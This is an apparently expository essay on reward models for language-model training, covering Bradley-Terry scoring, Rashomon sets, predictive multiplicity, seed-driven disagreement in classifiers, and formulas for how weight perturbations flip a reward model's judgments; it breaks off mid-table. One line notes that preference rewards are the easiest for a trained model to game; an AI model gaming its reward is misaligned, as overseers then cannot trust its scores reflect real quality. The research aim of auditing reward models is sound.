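# Weight-space sensitivity as a test of which judgments a reward model holds

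## What does it mean for a reward model to hold a judgment?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models, such as chat assistants, to give high-scoring answers more often. The reward model is itself trained on comparisons, in which people or other AI systems pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its scores mostly agree with those picks.

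Small changes to a reward model's weights can reverse some of its verdicts. Rounding the weights to save memory, adding a little noise to them, or repeating the training from another random seed often leaves the model about as accurate on a standard test but changes which answer it prefers in some pairs. Such a reversal could be a sign that the model never had much basis for its verdict on that pair. Whether it is depends on what it means for a reward model to hold a judgment. The phrase is shorthand and does not imply that the model has opinions or experience.

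### Building and using a reward model

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text. The language model's final layer normally turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace that layer with a small linear one that turns the internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. OpenAI did this with a model of 6 billion parameters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. The company's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

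The recipe has changed little since. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia put a linear layer on top of a 72-billion-parameter chat model and trained for one pass over a set of human preference pairs. Longer training did not help in that case, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that more than one pass can help.

A finished reward model has several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it scores the answers a language model produces during training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to replace human raters. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, argue that the output in all of these roles is really a decision. This is true of best-of-N, where only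 the top place counts, but it describes RLHF less exactly, because the size of the gap between two scores also affects how much training changes the language model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, therefore ask that a reward get both the order and the size of the gap right.

Reward models no longer supply all of the training signal. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers used no reward model because every training prompt had such a check and they wanted to keep a reward model's noise out of the training signal. For open-ended tasks, some developers use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that a language model judges one at a time before a formula combines the results into a score.

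Learned preference scores tend to remain in use for questions whose answers no program can check, including questions of value. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that puts RLHF last because a preference reward for open-ended quality is the easiest to game. That stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 38.6 to 53.0 percent.

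### From scores to judgments

The rule that links scores to preferences comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They supposed that each item in a contest has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how to get from there to the form that reward models use. Write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A). The result is

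P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over the preference pairs. The penalty on a pair is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 higher. It keeps growing as the rejected answer's score rises further above the chosen answer's. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

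Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Add any amount c(x) to every score for a prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, and it cancels:

[ r(x, A) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, B) + c(x) ] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary. A score of −4 does not mean that an answer is bad. The InstructGPT team had to choose a zero by hand, and shifted all scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged 0. The constant also has no effect on best-of-N, which compares answers to one prompt, or on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that first subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Score differences within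 a prompt therefore show what a reward model has learned from comparisons, while the raw score of a single answer does not.

An invented example will help define the terms. A user writes that her father has asked her to keep his diagnosis from her sister, and asks whether she should tell her sister anyway. Answer A is three sentences long and advises her to keep the secret for now and urge her father to talk to her sister himself. Answer B is a page long, with headings, and advises her to tell her sister at once because her sister would want to know.

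Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.1 and answer B a score of 1.8. The *margin* is the difference, 0.3, and its sign gives the model's *judgment*, which here is that A is better than B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this margin means a 57 percent chance that a rater would pick A. The judgment is a *value judgment* because it depends on what is good, fair or acceptable. It would not be one if the answers differed over the date of a battle, because a reader could look that up.

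Rounding the weights changes the scores to 1.9 and 2.0. The margin becomes −0.1, which puts B ahead, and this change of sign is called a *flip*.

Suppose also that raters usually chose the longer of two answers in the training data because longer answers tended to be more thorough. Length would then be a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the preferred answer in the data but doesn't make it better. A reward model that had learned to favor length would lean towards B whatever B advised.

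The same terms apply to generative reward models, a newer design that writes out its verdict in words. Shewale and colleagues define such a model's margin as the difference between its raw scores for the verdicts "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of presentation. The evidence is mixed on whether generative models rank answers better than models that output a single score. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same data, and the generative one did better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that single-score models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that generative models improved more with size.

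### Output, stability and grounds

In the plainest sense, a reward model holds a judgment when it outputs that judgment. This is a weak criterion because a model that gives each response a single score ranks every pair unless the scores tie exactly, even when neither response is better. Malik and colleagues built one part of their benchmark from such cases. The request "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a model that scores "red" far above "green" has no basis for that preference. They give a model credit when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

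In a stricter sense, a reward model holds a judgment only if the judgment would stay the same under a different but equally good set of weights. Preference data do not determine a single set. Writing about neural networks in general, Zhao notes that the weight settings with very low training loss usually form a high-dimensional region, and that some movements within it preserve the labels of the training examples while changing the margins. Two models that fit the data equally well can therefore disagree on a new pair. Statisticians call the collection of all such models a Rashomon set. A judgment is *weight-stable* if it keeps its sign under changes to the weights that leave overall performance about the same, and *weight-fragile* if it flips. The model in the example outputs "A over B" but does not hold that judgment in the stricter sense, because a rounding error undid it.

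In the most demanding sense, a reward model holds a judgment only if the margin comes from features that bear on the question, such as the father's wishes and the sister's interests. Preference labels cannot guarantee this. Zhao describes a rater who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not record how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two long answers. The reward model has to infer this from other pairs, and if the cautious answers in those pairs are also mostly long, length will fit the labels about as well as caution does.

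Perturbing a reward model's weights measures how stable its verdicts are. It is unclear what this shows about their grounds, because a stable verdict can be poorly grounded and a well-grounded one can be unstable. For example, if the longer answer won nearly everywhere in the training data, nearly every model that fits the data will favour length, and a verdict for the page-long answer B could survive any number of retrainings even if length were its only basis.

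A fragile judgment may accurately reflect a close call. People disagree on such questions too, and the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Where raters split evenly, the correct margin under the Bradley-Terry formula is near zero, so a small change to the weights can easily reverse the judgment. Shewale and colleagues count flips against the unrounded model without assuming that the unrounded model was right. They call the share of judgments that flip "churn", and write that "churn is instability, not damage".

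### Stability in philosophy

Philosophers have tied belief to stability before. In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) proposes, roughly, that a rational person believes a claim when its probability is high and would stay high if they learned anything compatible with what they already believe. The account has critics, and Staffel (2016) examined whether it can meet two further constraints from the literature. Leitgeb's account also concerns stability under new evidence, whereas changing a reward model's weights provides no evidence.

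In his 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls asked which moral judgments are reliable enough to base principles on. One of his requirements was that competent judges at other times and places had decided similar cases the same way. If a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third cannot say, none of those verdicts counts. This requirement is very close to retraining a reward model several times and checking whether the copies agree.

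But stability was only one of seven requirements. Rawls also required that the judge had looked carefully into the facts and had nothing to gain from the outcome. And he chose the judges for their intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy, without looking at their verdicts. Retrained copies of a reward model have not been screened this way, and they share their training data, so any bias in the data is likely to appear in all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among Rawls's judges would be.

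Disagreement between copies is also hard to interpret. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that his Oxford contemporaries tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language and that Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He would probably have rejected it too had he gone to Harvard, yet where he studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound. A random seed is the same sort of influence. Vavova argues that learning of such an influence undermines a belief when it is evidence of error, which it cannot always be, since every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it. Likewise, a flip in a reward model's verdict shows that the seed or the rounding mattered, but showing that the original verdict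 was a mistake takes further evidence.

### Changing the weights and changing the input

A more familiar way to probe a reward model is to keep its weights fixed and change the text. Testers add typos, reword the prompt or rewrite an answer, and see whether the judgment changes. In the example, a tester could pad answer A with filler until it is as long as B. If A's score jumps although its advice is the same, length is affecting the score. This test can identify the feature responsible, but only if the tester thinks to vary it.

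Changing the weights leaves the text alone and doesn't require guessing which feature to vary, but it also doesn't show which feature is responsible. A single judgment can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model that judges answers by length will reverse its verdict when someone pads answer A, yet may give the same verdict on the original pair after every retraining.

The proposal is to perturb a reward model's weights, note which of its value judgments flip, and send those to people for review. This is reasonable because if equally accurate versions of the model disagree on a judgment, the training data did not settle it, and errors and spurious features may well be concentrated among such judgments. However, a spurious feature present throughout the training data could produce judgments that stay the same when the weights are rounded or the model is retrained, and a review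 that starts from the flips would miss them.

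## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the same case?

Two models can have the same overall accuracy but make their mistakes on different cases, because overall accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes. Statisticians noticed this in much simpler models long before anyone trained a reward model. Their work includes ways to count the cases on which models disagree and several explanations for the disagreement.

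### The Rashomon effect and the Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman named a problem in statistics after the film. In *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), he complained that his colleagues almost always assumed a particular random process had produced their data and then estimated its details. He wanted them to make more use of algorithms that predict well and treat the process as unknown.

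Leo Breiman argued that data often fail to single out a model. There are 142,506 ways to pick five of 30 variables for a linear equation, and many of those equations may fit almost equally well but differ on which variables matter. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that people who assume a data-generating model therefore cannot determine which model generated the data.

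Later researchers turned the effect into a set with a definition. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, states the usual version. Let F be a class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Let L(f) be the loss of model f on a dataset, and L* the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

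If the loss is the error rate, ε is 0.01, and the best model errs on 20 percent of cases, then the set contains every model in F that errs on at most 21 percent.

For very simple models, researchers can list every model that is about as accurate as the best one. Parikh describes an algorithm that did this for small decision trees on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending. More than 1,000 trees came within 1 percent of the best one, and they differed substantially in structure and in the variables they used. Nobody can make such a list for a large neural network, so researchers sample the set by retraining or perturbing a model.

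Developers partly decide which models count as equally good. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point out that most definitions compare models on loss alone. Their own definition lets a developer require similar results on several measures at once. Two reward models could have the same average score on a benchmark even though one is better at judging mathematics and the other at judging safety. A definition based on the average would count them as equally good, and some of their disagreements would then come from a real difference in competence.

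### Counting the disputed cases

Breiman worried mainly about explanations. For a defendant or a loan applicant, the more immediate concern is that equally good models may give different answers about them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) called this predictive multiplicity and proposed two measures of it. Both compare a baseline, the model that a developer would otherwise use, with the other models in the Rashomon set.

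*Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline's. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

A small example shows the difference. Three models each label ten cases yes or no, and A is the baseline.

| Case | A (baseline) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
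| 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 to 10 | right | right | right |

All three models are 80 percent accurate. With only two possible labels, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. B therefore disagrees with A on cases 1 and 3, and C disagrees with A on cases 1, 2, 4 and 5. On five of the ten cases, at least one of B and C disagrees with A, so ambiguity is 50 percent. Switching from A to B would change two predictions and switching to C would change four. Discrepancy is the larger of the two as a share of all cases, or 40 percent.

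With two labels, the models' accuracy limits discrepancy. One model must be wrong wherever two disagree, so two models that each err on 20 percent of cases can disagree on at most 40 percent. Ambiguity can exceed that limit when more models are compared. For example, if five models are each wrong on a different two of the ten cases, all are 80 percent accurate, yet every case is in dispute. Adding a model to the comparison can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so an ambiguity figure means little without the number of models compared.

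Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended both measures to models that output probabilities. They also interpreted ambiguity as the share of cases a system would leave undecided if it abstained whenever any competing model conflicted with it.

Ambiguity and discrepancy carry over directly to reward models, because a judgment also has two possible values. The original model is the baseline, and a flip is a judgment that conflicts with it. Ambiguity is the share of judgments that people would have to review if every flipped judgment were sent to them, and discrepancy is the largest share that a single update could change.

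Marx and colleagues worked out how to compute both measures exactly for linear classifiers and applied them to predicting reoffending. According to Parikh's summary, the classification of more than 10 percent of people depended on the choice of model.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. If test performance is the only criterion for choosing among these models, incidental details such as the random seed determine which one training produces.

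One of the researchers' simplest examples is an epidemic. Early on, each infected person infects β others per day and remains infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and that rate is all that can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10, so both settings fit the early data equally well. But under the standard equations, about 23 percent of the population is infected at the peak when D is 5, and about 40 percent when D is 10. In the researchers' own simulation, two settings that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

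Large neural networks with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but any two gave different labels to 16 percent of the test images on average. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings, they disagreed on 51 percent. Copies of a larger classifier with more pretraining reached 86.2 percent accuracy and disagreed less, on 6 percent of the original test images and 25 percent of ObjectNet.

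The same team also tested whether the seed affects how much a model relies on stereotypes. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. Accuracy on the original task was only weakly related to this reliance on gender, so choosing the most accurate model would have done little to avoid it.

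Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a spurious feature that predicts the label so well that the most accurate model has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Copies retrained on the same images would probably all rely on the ink, because it makes each of them more accurate. The gender associations varied between copies because a model could do the task well with or without them. Comparing retrained copies can therefore reveal a spurious feature only if a model can do well without it.

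### What more data can and cannot remove

Collecting more training data is the obvious remedy for disagreement, and whether it works depends on the cause. Parikh distinguishes three groups of causes.

The *statistical* causes of disagreement are small samples and noisy labels. With few examples, a worse model can match a better one by luck. The usual bound on how much luck can distort the comparison is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. This kind of disagreement fades as data accumulate.

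*Structural* causes lie in the learning problem. A neural network's loss has many separate low points, and the data may lack the information needed to tell two explanations apart. More data of the same kind does not remove this disagreement. When information is missing, resolving the disagreement requires either a different kind of data, such as an experiment or a new measurement, or an assumption that the existing data cannot test.

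*Procedural* causes are choices made in training, such as the starting weights, when training stops and the restrictions on the model. Better algorithms or fewer restrictions could in principle remove them, but more data does not address them directly.

All of these can affect one reward model. In the earlier example of medical questions, caution and length tend to go together. If a few cautious answers are short, the uncertainty is statistical, because a model that rewards length will get some comparisons wrong and enough comparisons will reveal the error. If every cautious answer is long, more comparisons of the same kind will not separate caution from length. This uncertainty is structural, and resolving it takes new pairs in which the cautious answer is shorter. Until someone collects them, a procedural accident such as the random seed may determine which feature the model relies on.

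As this example suggests, the causes are hard to separate in practice. Parikh lists dependence on the starting weights as a procedural cause, but it matters largely because the loss has many low points, which is a structural cause. He accepts that separating the causes cleanly would require knowing what perfect optimization would have produced. So when a judgment flips under a new seed, a developer can't tell from the flip whether buying more labels would settle it.

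Ganesh and colleagues classify development choices by why developers make them. Developers make intentional choices knowing how they will affect the model, conventional choices out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary choices, such as the seed, without knowing the effect. Rounding a reward model's weights to save memory is usually a conventional choice with respect to its judgments, since the developer wants a smaller model and rarely knows which judgments will change. Conventional choices can also make models agree, as when several developers' reward models share a judgment only because they started from the same popular language model.

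### Which kind of randomness matters most

Changing the random seed usually changes the starting weights (the initialization) and the order in which training examples arrive. With dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, it also changes which parts are switched off. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied these sources of randomness one at a time in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*.

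They used five datasets: three tables of numbers describing spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, and two collections of small images. For each dataset they trained four pools of 100 networks. The networks differed only in initialization in the first pool, only in data order in the second, only in dropout in the third, and in all three in the fourth. Repeating this with four batch sizes gave 80 pools and 8,000 networks. Within each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, and they tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They measured ambiguity as the share of test cases on which at least two of those networks disagreed.

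Initialization was the main source of disagreement on the three tabular datasets. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had the highest ambiguity, and pools in which everything varied had about as much. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout mostly agreed.

The pools with the most disagreement tended to have the smallest Rashomon sets, so a larger set need not mean more ambiguity. Varying the starting weights spread the networks' accuracies more widely than varying data order or dropout did (a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the spoken letters, against about 1 point), so fewer networks came close enough to the best one to be included.

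This is compatible with the rule that adding a model can never lower ambiguity, because the rule applies to adding models to a single set, while the study compares sets produced in different ways. In the ten-case example, a hundred networks with different weights that all gave A's answers would have no ambiguity, while a set containing only A and C would have an ambiguity of 40 percent. Neural networks have many such duplicates. As Parikh notes, rearranging the k neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives k! settings of the weights that compute the same function. Counting the good weight settings is therefore a poor way to estimate how many judgments are open to dispute.

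The pattern was weaker on images. The sources of randomness had nearly indistinguishable effects on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where ambiguity generally stayed below 20 percent. Ambiguity reached about 50 percent on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. The image networks had a different design from the tabular ones, so the study cannot establish whether the data or the design made initialization less important.

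Apicella and colleagues also found that on several datasets the disagreement was concentrated in a small group of cases and the rest were stable, while on the two image sets it was spread more widely. Reviewing the disputed cases takes much less work when they form a small group.

The researchers also compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer, to see whether the same input features appeared most important in each. The overlap was generally lowest when initialization varied, and this difference was also clearer on the tabular data. Their methods only estimate a feature's importance and do not establish what caused the answer. Still, the result suggests that a retrained model can reach the same judgment on different grounds.

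These were small networks trained from random weights. In a reward model only the new final layer begins at random, so the closest counterpart to initialization is the choice of which language model to start from. The BERT experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this choice matters, though the evidence comes from only five copies of BERT. In a second task, which was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same copy tended to resemble one another in how strongly they linked occupations with gender.

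### Toxicity classifiers

Judging whether a post is toxic is closer to a reward model's value judgments than recognising a digit. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how much toxicity decisions depend on the random seed.

They fine-tuned a language model of about 355 million parameters 40 times on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups that human annotators had labelled toxic or not. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They kept the 35 models that performed about as well as a publicly available one. They then repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a collection of online comments called Jigsaw, training 20 models and keeping 16.

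The team tested both groups on statements from four datasets. At least two of the 35 ToxiGen models disagreed on 34.2 percent of the statements, and at least two of the 16 Jigsaw models disagreed on 23.9 percent. The researchers call this share arbitrariness, which is ambiguity without a fixed baseline. Two models picked at random disagreed on only 8.3 percent of statements in the ToxiGen group and 6.9 percent in the Jigsaw group. A developer who retrained once and compared the two versions would find about a quarter as many disputed statements as one who trained 35 models.

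Gomez and colleagues overstate the randomness when they liken the result to judges who flip a coin in 34 percent of their cases. If every model had decided the disputed statements by a fair coin flip, two models would have disagreed on about 17 percent of all statements, twice the measured rate. The measured rate corresponds to an average split of about 5 models against 30 on a disputed statement. Most of the disputed statements probably had a clear majority verdict, and the seed determined whether a particular model's verdict matched it.

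The headline figure also includes unfamiliar material. Three of the four test datasets came from outside ToxiGen, and the public model used as the standard scored 58 to 68 percent on them, compared with 83 percent on ToxiGen. On ToxiGen alone, where the statements were of the kind the models had trained on, arbitrariness was still 28.6 percent, and two randomly chosen models disagreed on 6.8 percent of statements.

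These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many errors the models shared. The fine-tuned models averaged 85 percent accuracy on ToxiGen, so each was wrong on about 15 percent of statements. If two such models disagree on 6.8 percent, each is wrong alone on about 3.4 percent, and both are wrong on the remaining 11.6 percent. A single retrained copy would disagree with a model on less than a quarter of that model's errors. Comparing all 35 would expose more of them, but would also leave more disputed statements to check.

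The rate of disagreement varied by the group a statement targeted. The ToxiGen models disagreed on about 35 percent of statements attacking LGBTQ people and about 30 percent of misogynist or misandrist statements. The Jigsaw models disagreed on racist statements more than twice as often as on misogynist or misandrist ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 38 percent for statements about race and 20 percent for misogynist or misandrist ones, which is slightly less than double, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

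Gomez and colleagues describe two ways this can harm a group. Its members may get less reliable protection from abuse, and they may lose their own posts if a classifier labels words that are harmless within the group as toxic.

The team then asked whether the models were simply reproducing disagreements among people. In two datasets that recorded each annotator's label, the models disagreed more on statements that had divided the annotators, although the models had never seen those divisions. But they also often disagreed on statements that the researchers classed as clear because no annotator had dissented. That label is less reliable in one of the datasets, where the number of annotators per statement ranged from 1 to 815, because a statement with only one annotator always counts as clear. If the pattern holds for reward models, reviewers of flipped judgments would see some questions that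 people settle easily and others on which the reviewers themselves would disagree.

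## How is a judgment's sensitivity to the weights measured?

Gomez and colleagues found disputed toxicity verdicts by training the same classifier dozens of times. Doing this with a large reward model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to produce alternative models with less, usually by making small changes to the weights of an existing model. In every case, the tester records how far the margin moves in each altered model and whether the judgment flips. The methods differ in which weight changes they allow, and a judgment can look stable under one kind of change and fragile under another.

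### Retraining from new seeds

The most direct method is to retrain the model from N random seeds and count how many of the comparably good copies reverse the judgment. Researchers call such a group a deep ensemble. Its members can end up in widely separated regions of weight space that small changes to a single model can't reach.

The compute and storage needed grow in proportion to N, the number of copies. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces both by leaving each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adding to it the product BA of two much thinner matrices, which together form an *adapter*. Developers train only the adapter. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters by training about 6 million adapter weights. A typical adapter run took 5 to 20 minutes in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski,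 Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods. But the copies then share one original model, so they probably share many of its preferences.

Retraining can also miss a lot of disagreement. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out that any incomplete sample of the Rashomon set underestimates the disagreement within it. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) compared several methods on six small financial and medical datasets, allowing each method the same increase in loss. On two of the datasets, retrained networks showed almost no ambiguity, while randomly perturbed copies of a single network showed plenty.

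Retraining produces only the models that the training procedure tends to reach, whereas the Rashomon set also includes many that no training run would find. Retraining is therefore the right method for a developer who wants to know what judgment another run would have produced, but a poor way to find out which judgments the data do not determine.

### The variance of a margin

The methods that perturb a single model have a common mathematical core. Let w be the list of all the weights and m(w) the margin on one pair of answers. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the margin becomes approximately

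m(w + δ) ≈ m(w) + g′δ.

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each weight. The product g′δ multiplies each weight's change by its entry in g and adds the results.

Now suppose that the changes are random and average zero. Their covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each weight's change on its diagonal, and its other entries describe how the changes to different weights vary together. To first order, the average margin stays at m, and its variance is

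E[(g′δ)²] = g′ E[δδ′] g = g′Σg.

If the changes follow a normal distribution, so does the new margin, and the probability that its sign differs from the original is

flip probability = Φ( −|m| / √(g′Σg) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A judgment is therefore fragile when its margin is small compared with how far the margin typically moves.

Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, with weights 1.0 and 0.2. Independent random changes to these weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.0, because the training data constrain the first weight much more tightly than the second. In a model this simple, the gradient of the margin between two answers is the difference between their features.

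In one pair, the answers differ by 0.5 on the first feature and not at all on the second. The margin is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its standard deviation is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The margin would have to move ten standard deviations to flip the judgment, so the probability of a flip is practically zero.

In another pair, the answers differ by 2.5 on the second feature and not at all on the first. The margin is again 0.5 (0.2 × 2.5), so the scores alone can't distinguish this judgment from the previous one. But the margin's standard deviation is 1.0 × 2.5 = 2.5. The margin is therefore only a fifth of a standard deviation from zero, and the flip probability is Φ(−0.2), or about 42 percent.

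A real reward model's final layer has a similar structure. It is linear, so the gradient with respect to its weights is exactly the difference between the network's internal states at the ends of the two answers. Backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients during training) gives the part of g for the earlier layers.

The variance has to be that of the margin between the two scores, not of each score separately. Suppose each score has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, which could easily happen for two answers to the same prompt. Treating the scores as independent would give the margin a variance of 2. The correct variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, because changes that raise both scores equally don't affect the margin.

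The formula treats the margin as a linear function of the weights, which is reasonable only for small changes. It also never gives a flip probability above one half. If a judgment flips in 80 percent of perturbed models, the perturbation is shifting the average margin as well as spreading the margin around it.

### What counts as a small change

The formula does not specify how large Σ should be, and any judgment will flip with enough noise. Adding the same amount of noise to every weight does not solve this, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely alters a layer whose weights are around 1 but is about ten times as large as the weights in a layer where they are around 0.001.

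A deeper problem is that the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying one layer of such a network by a positive number and dividing the next layer by the same number leaves every output unchanged, but it changes how the network responds to noise in the weights.

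Two networks can give every answer the same score and still differ in how easily noise in their weights reverses a judgment. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes the score w₂ × max(0, w₁x), where answer A has x = 0.5 and answer B has x = 0. If both weights are 1, A's margin over B is 0.5. Changing the weights to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves this margin and all others unchanged. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is then added to each weight, the judgment reverses only when w₂ becomes negative. This requires a drop of more than ten standard deviations in the first version, which practically never happens, but only more than one in the second, which happens about 16 percent of the time.

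Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have richer symmetries than rescaling alone, according to *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026). For example, multiplying the query weights in a standard attention layer by some factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently the models behave.

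*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for this by multiplying a measure of the loss's curvature by the squared size of the weights, so that rescaling a layer no longer affects the result. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats all weight settings that compute the same function as a single point, and measures the distance between points by how much the network's outputs change on the training examples. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes a similar approach to defining flatness. These methods are mathematically cleaner than adding noise, but they would be much harder to compute for a reward model with billions of weights.

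The usual remedy is to set a loss tolerance, which means increasing the perturbation only until the model's overall performance begins to suffer. This removes much of the arbitrariness. The version of the one-unit network with weights 10 and 0.1 is more sensitive to noise, so it reaches the tolerance with less noise. But a single limit on loss determines only the total amount of noise, not how to divide it among layers.

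A loss tolerance alone also doesn't define a set of weights that can be sampled evenly. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a rectified network with one hidden layer, the connected region of low loss around a minimum has infinite volume, because rescaling the weights gives endless settings that compute the same functions. In practice, methods must also keep the perturbed weights near the original ones, so they still depend on raw distance.

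Hsu and Calmon suggest setting the tolerance by the statistical uncertainty in the measured loss, so that the Rashomon set contains the models a developer could not confidently rank below the best one. For a reward model with 80 percent accuracy, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points on 2,000 held-out pairs and about 0.45 on 8,000. A developer with more test data would therefore use a tighter tolerance and find fewer fragile judgments in the same model.

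Even with a fixed tolerance, the measured sensitivity depends heavily on how a method distributes the noise among the weights. In the earlier model with weights 1.0 and 0.2, suppose that changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the total training loss by ½(100δ₁² + δ₂²). The multipliers 100 and 1 are the *curvatures* of the loss, so the data constrain the first weight far more than the second. The table compares four ways of distributing the noise, each scaled to raise the loss by 1 on average.

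| Noise | Standard deviations for the two weights | Flip probability, difference on first feature | Flip probability, difference on second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both weights | 0.14 and 0.14 | near 0 | 8% |
| Proportional to each weight | 0.14 and 0.03 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Only on the flatter weight | 0 and 1.41 | 0 | 44% |
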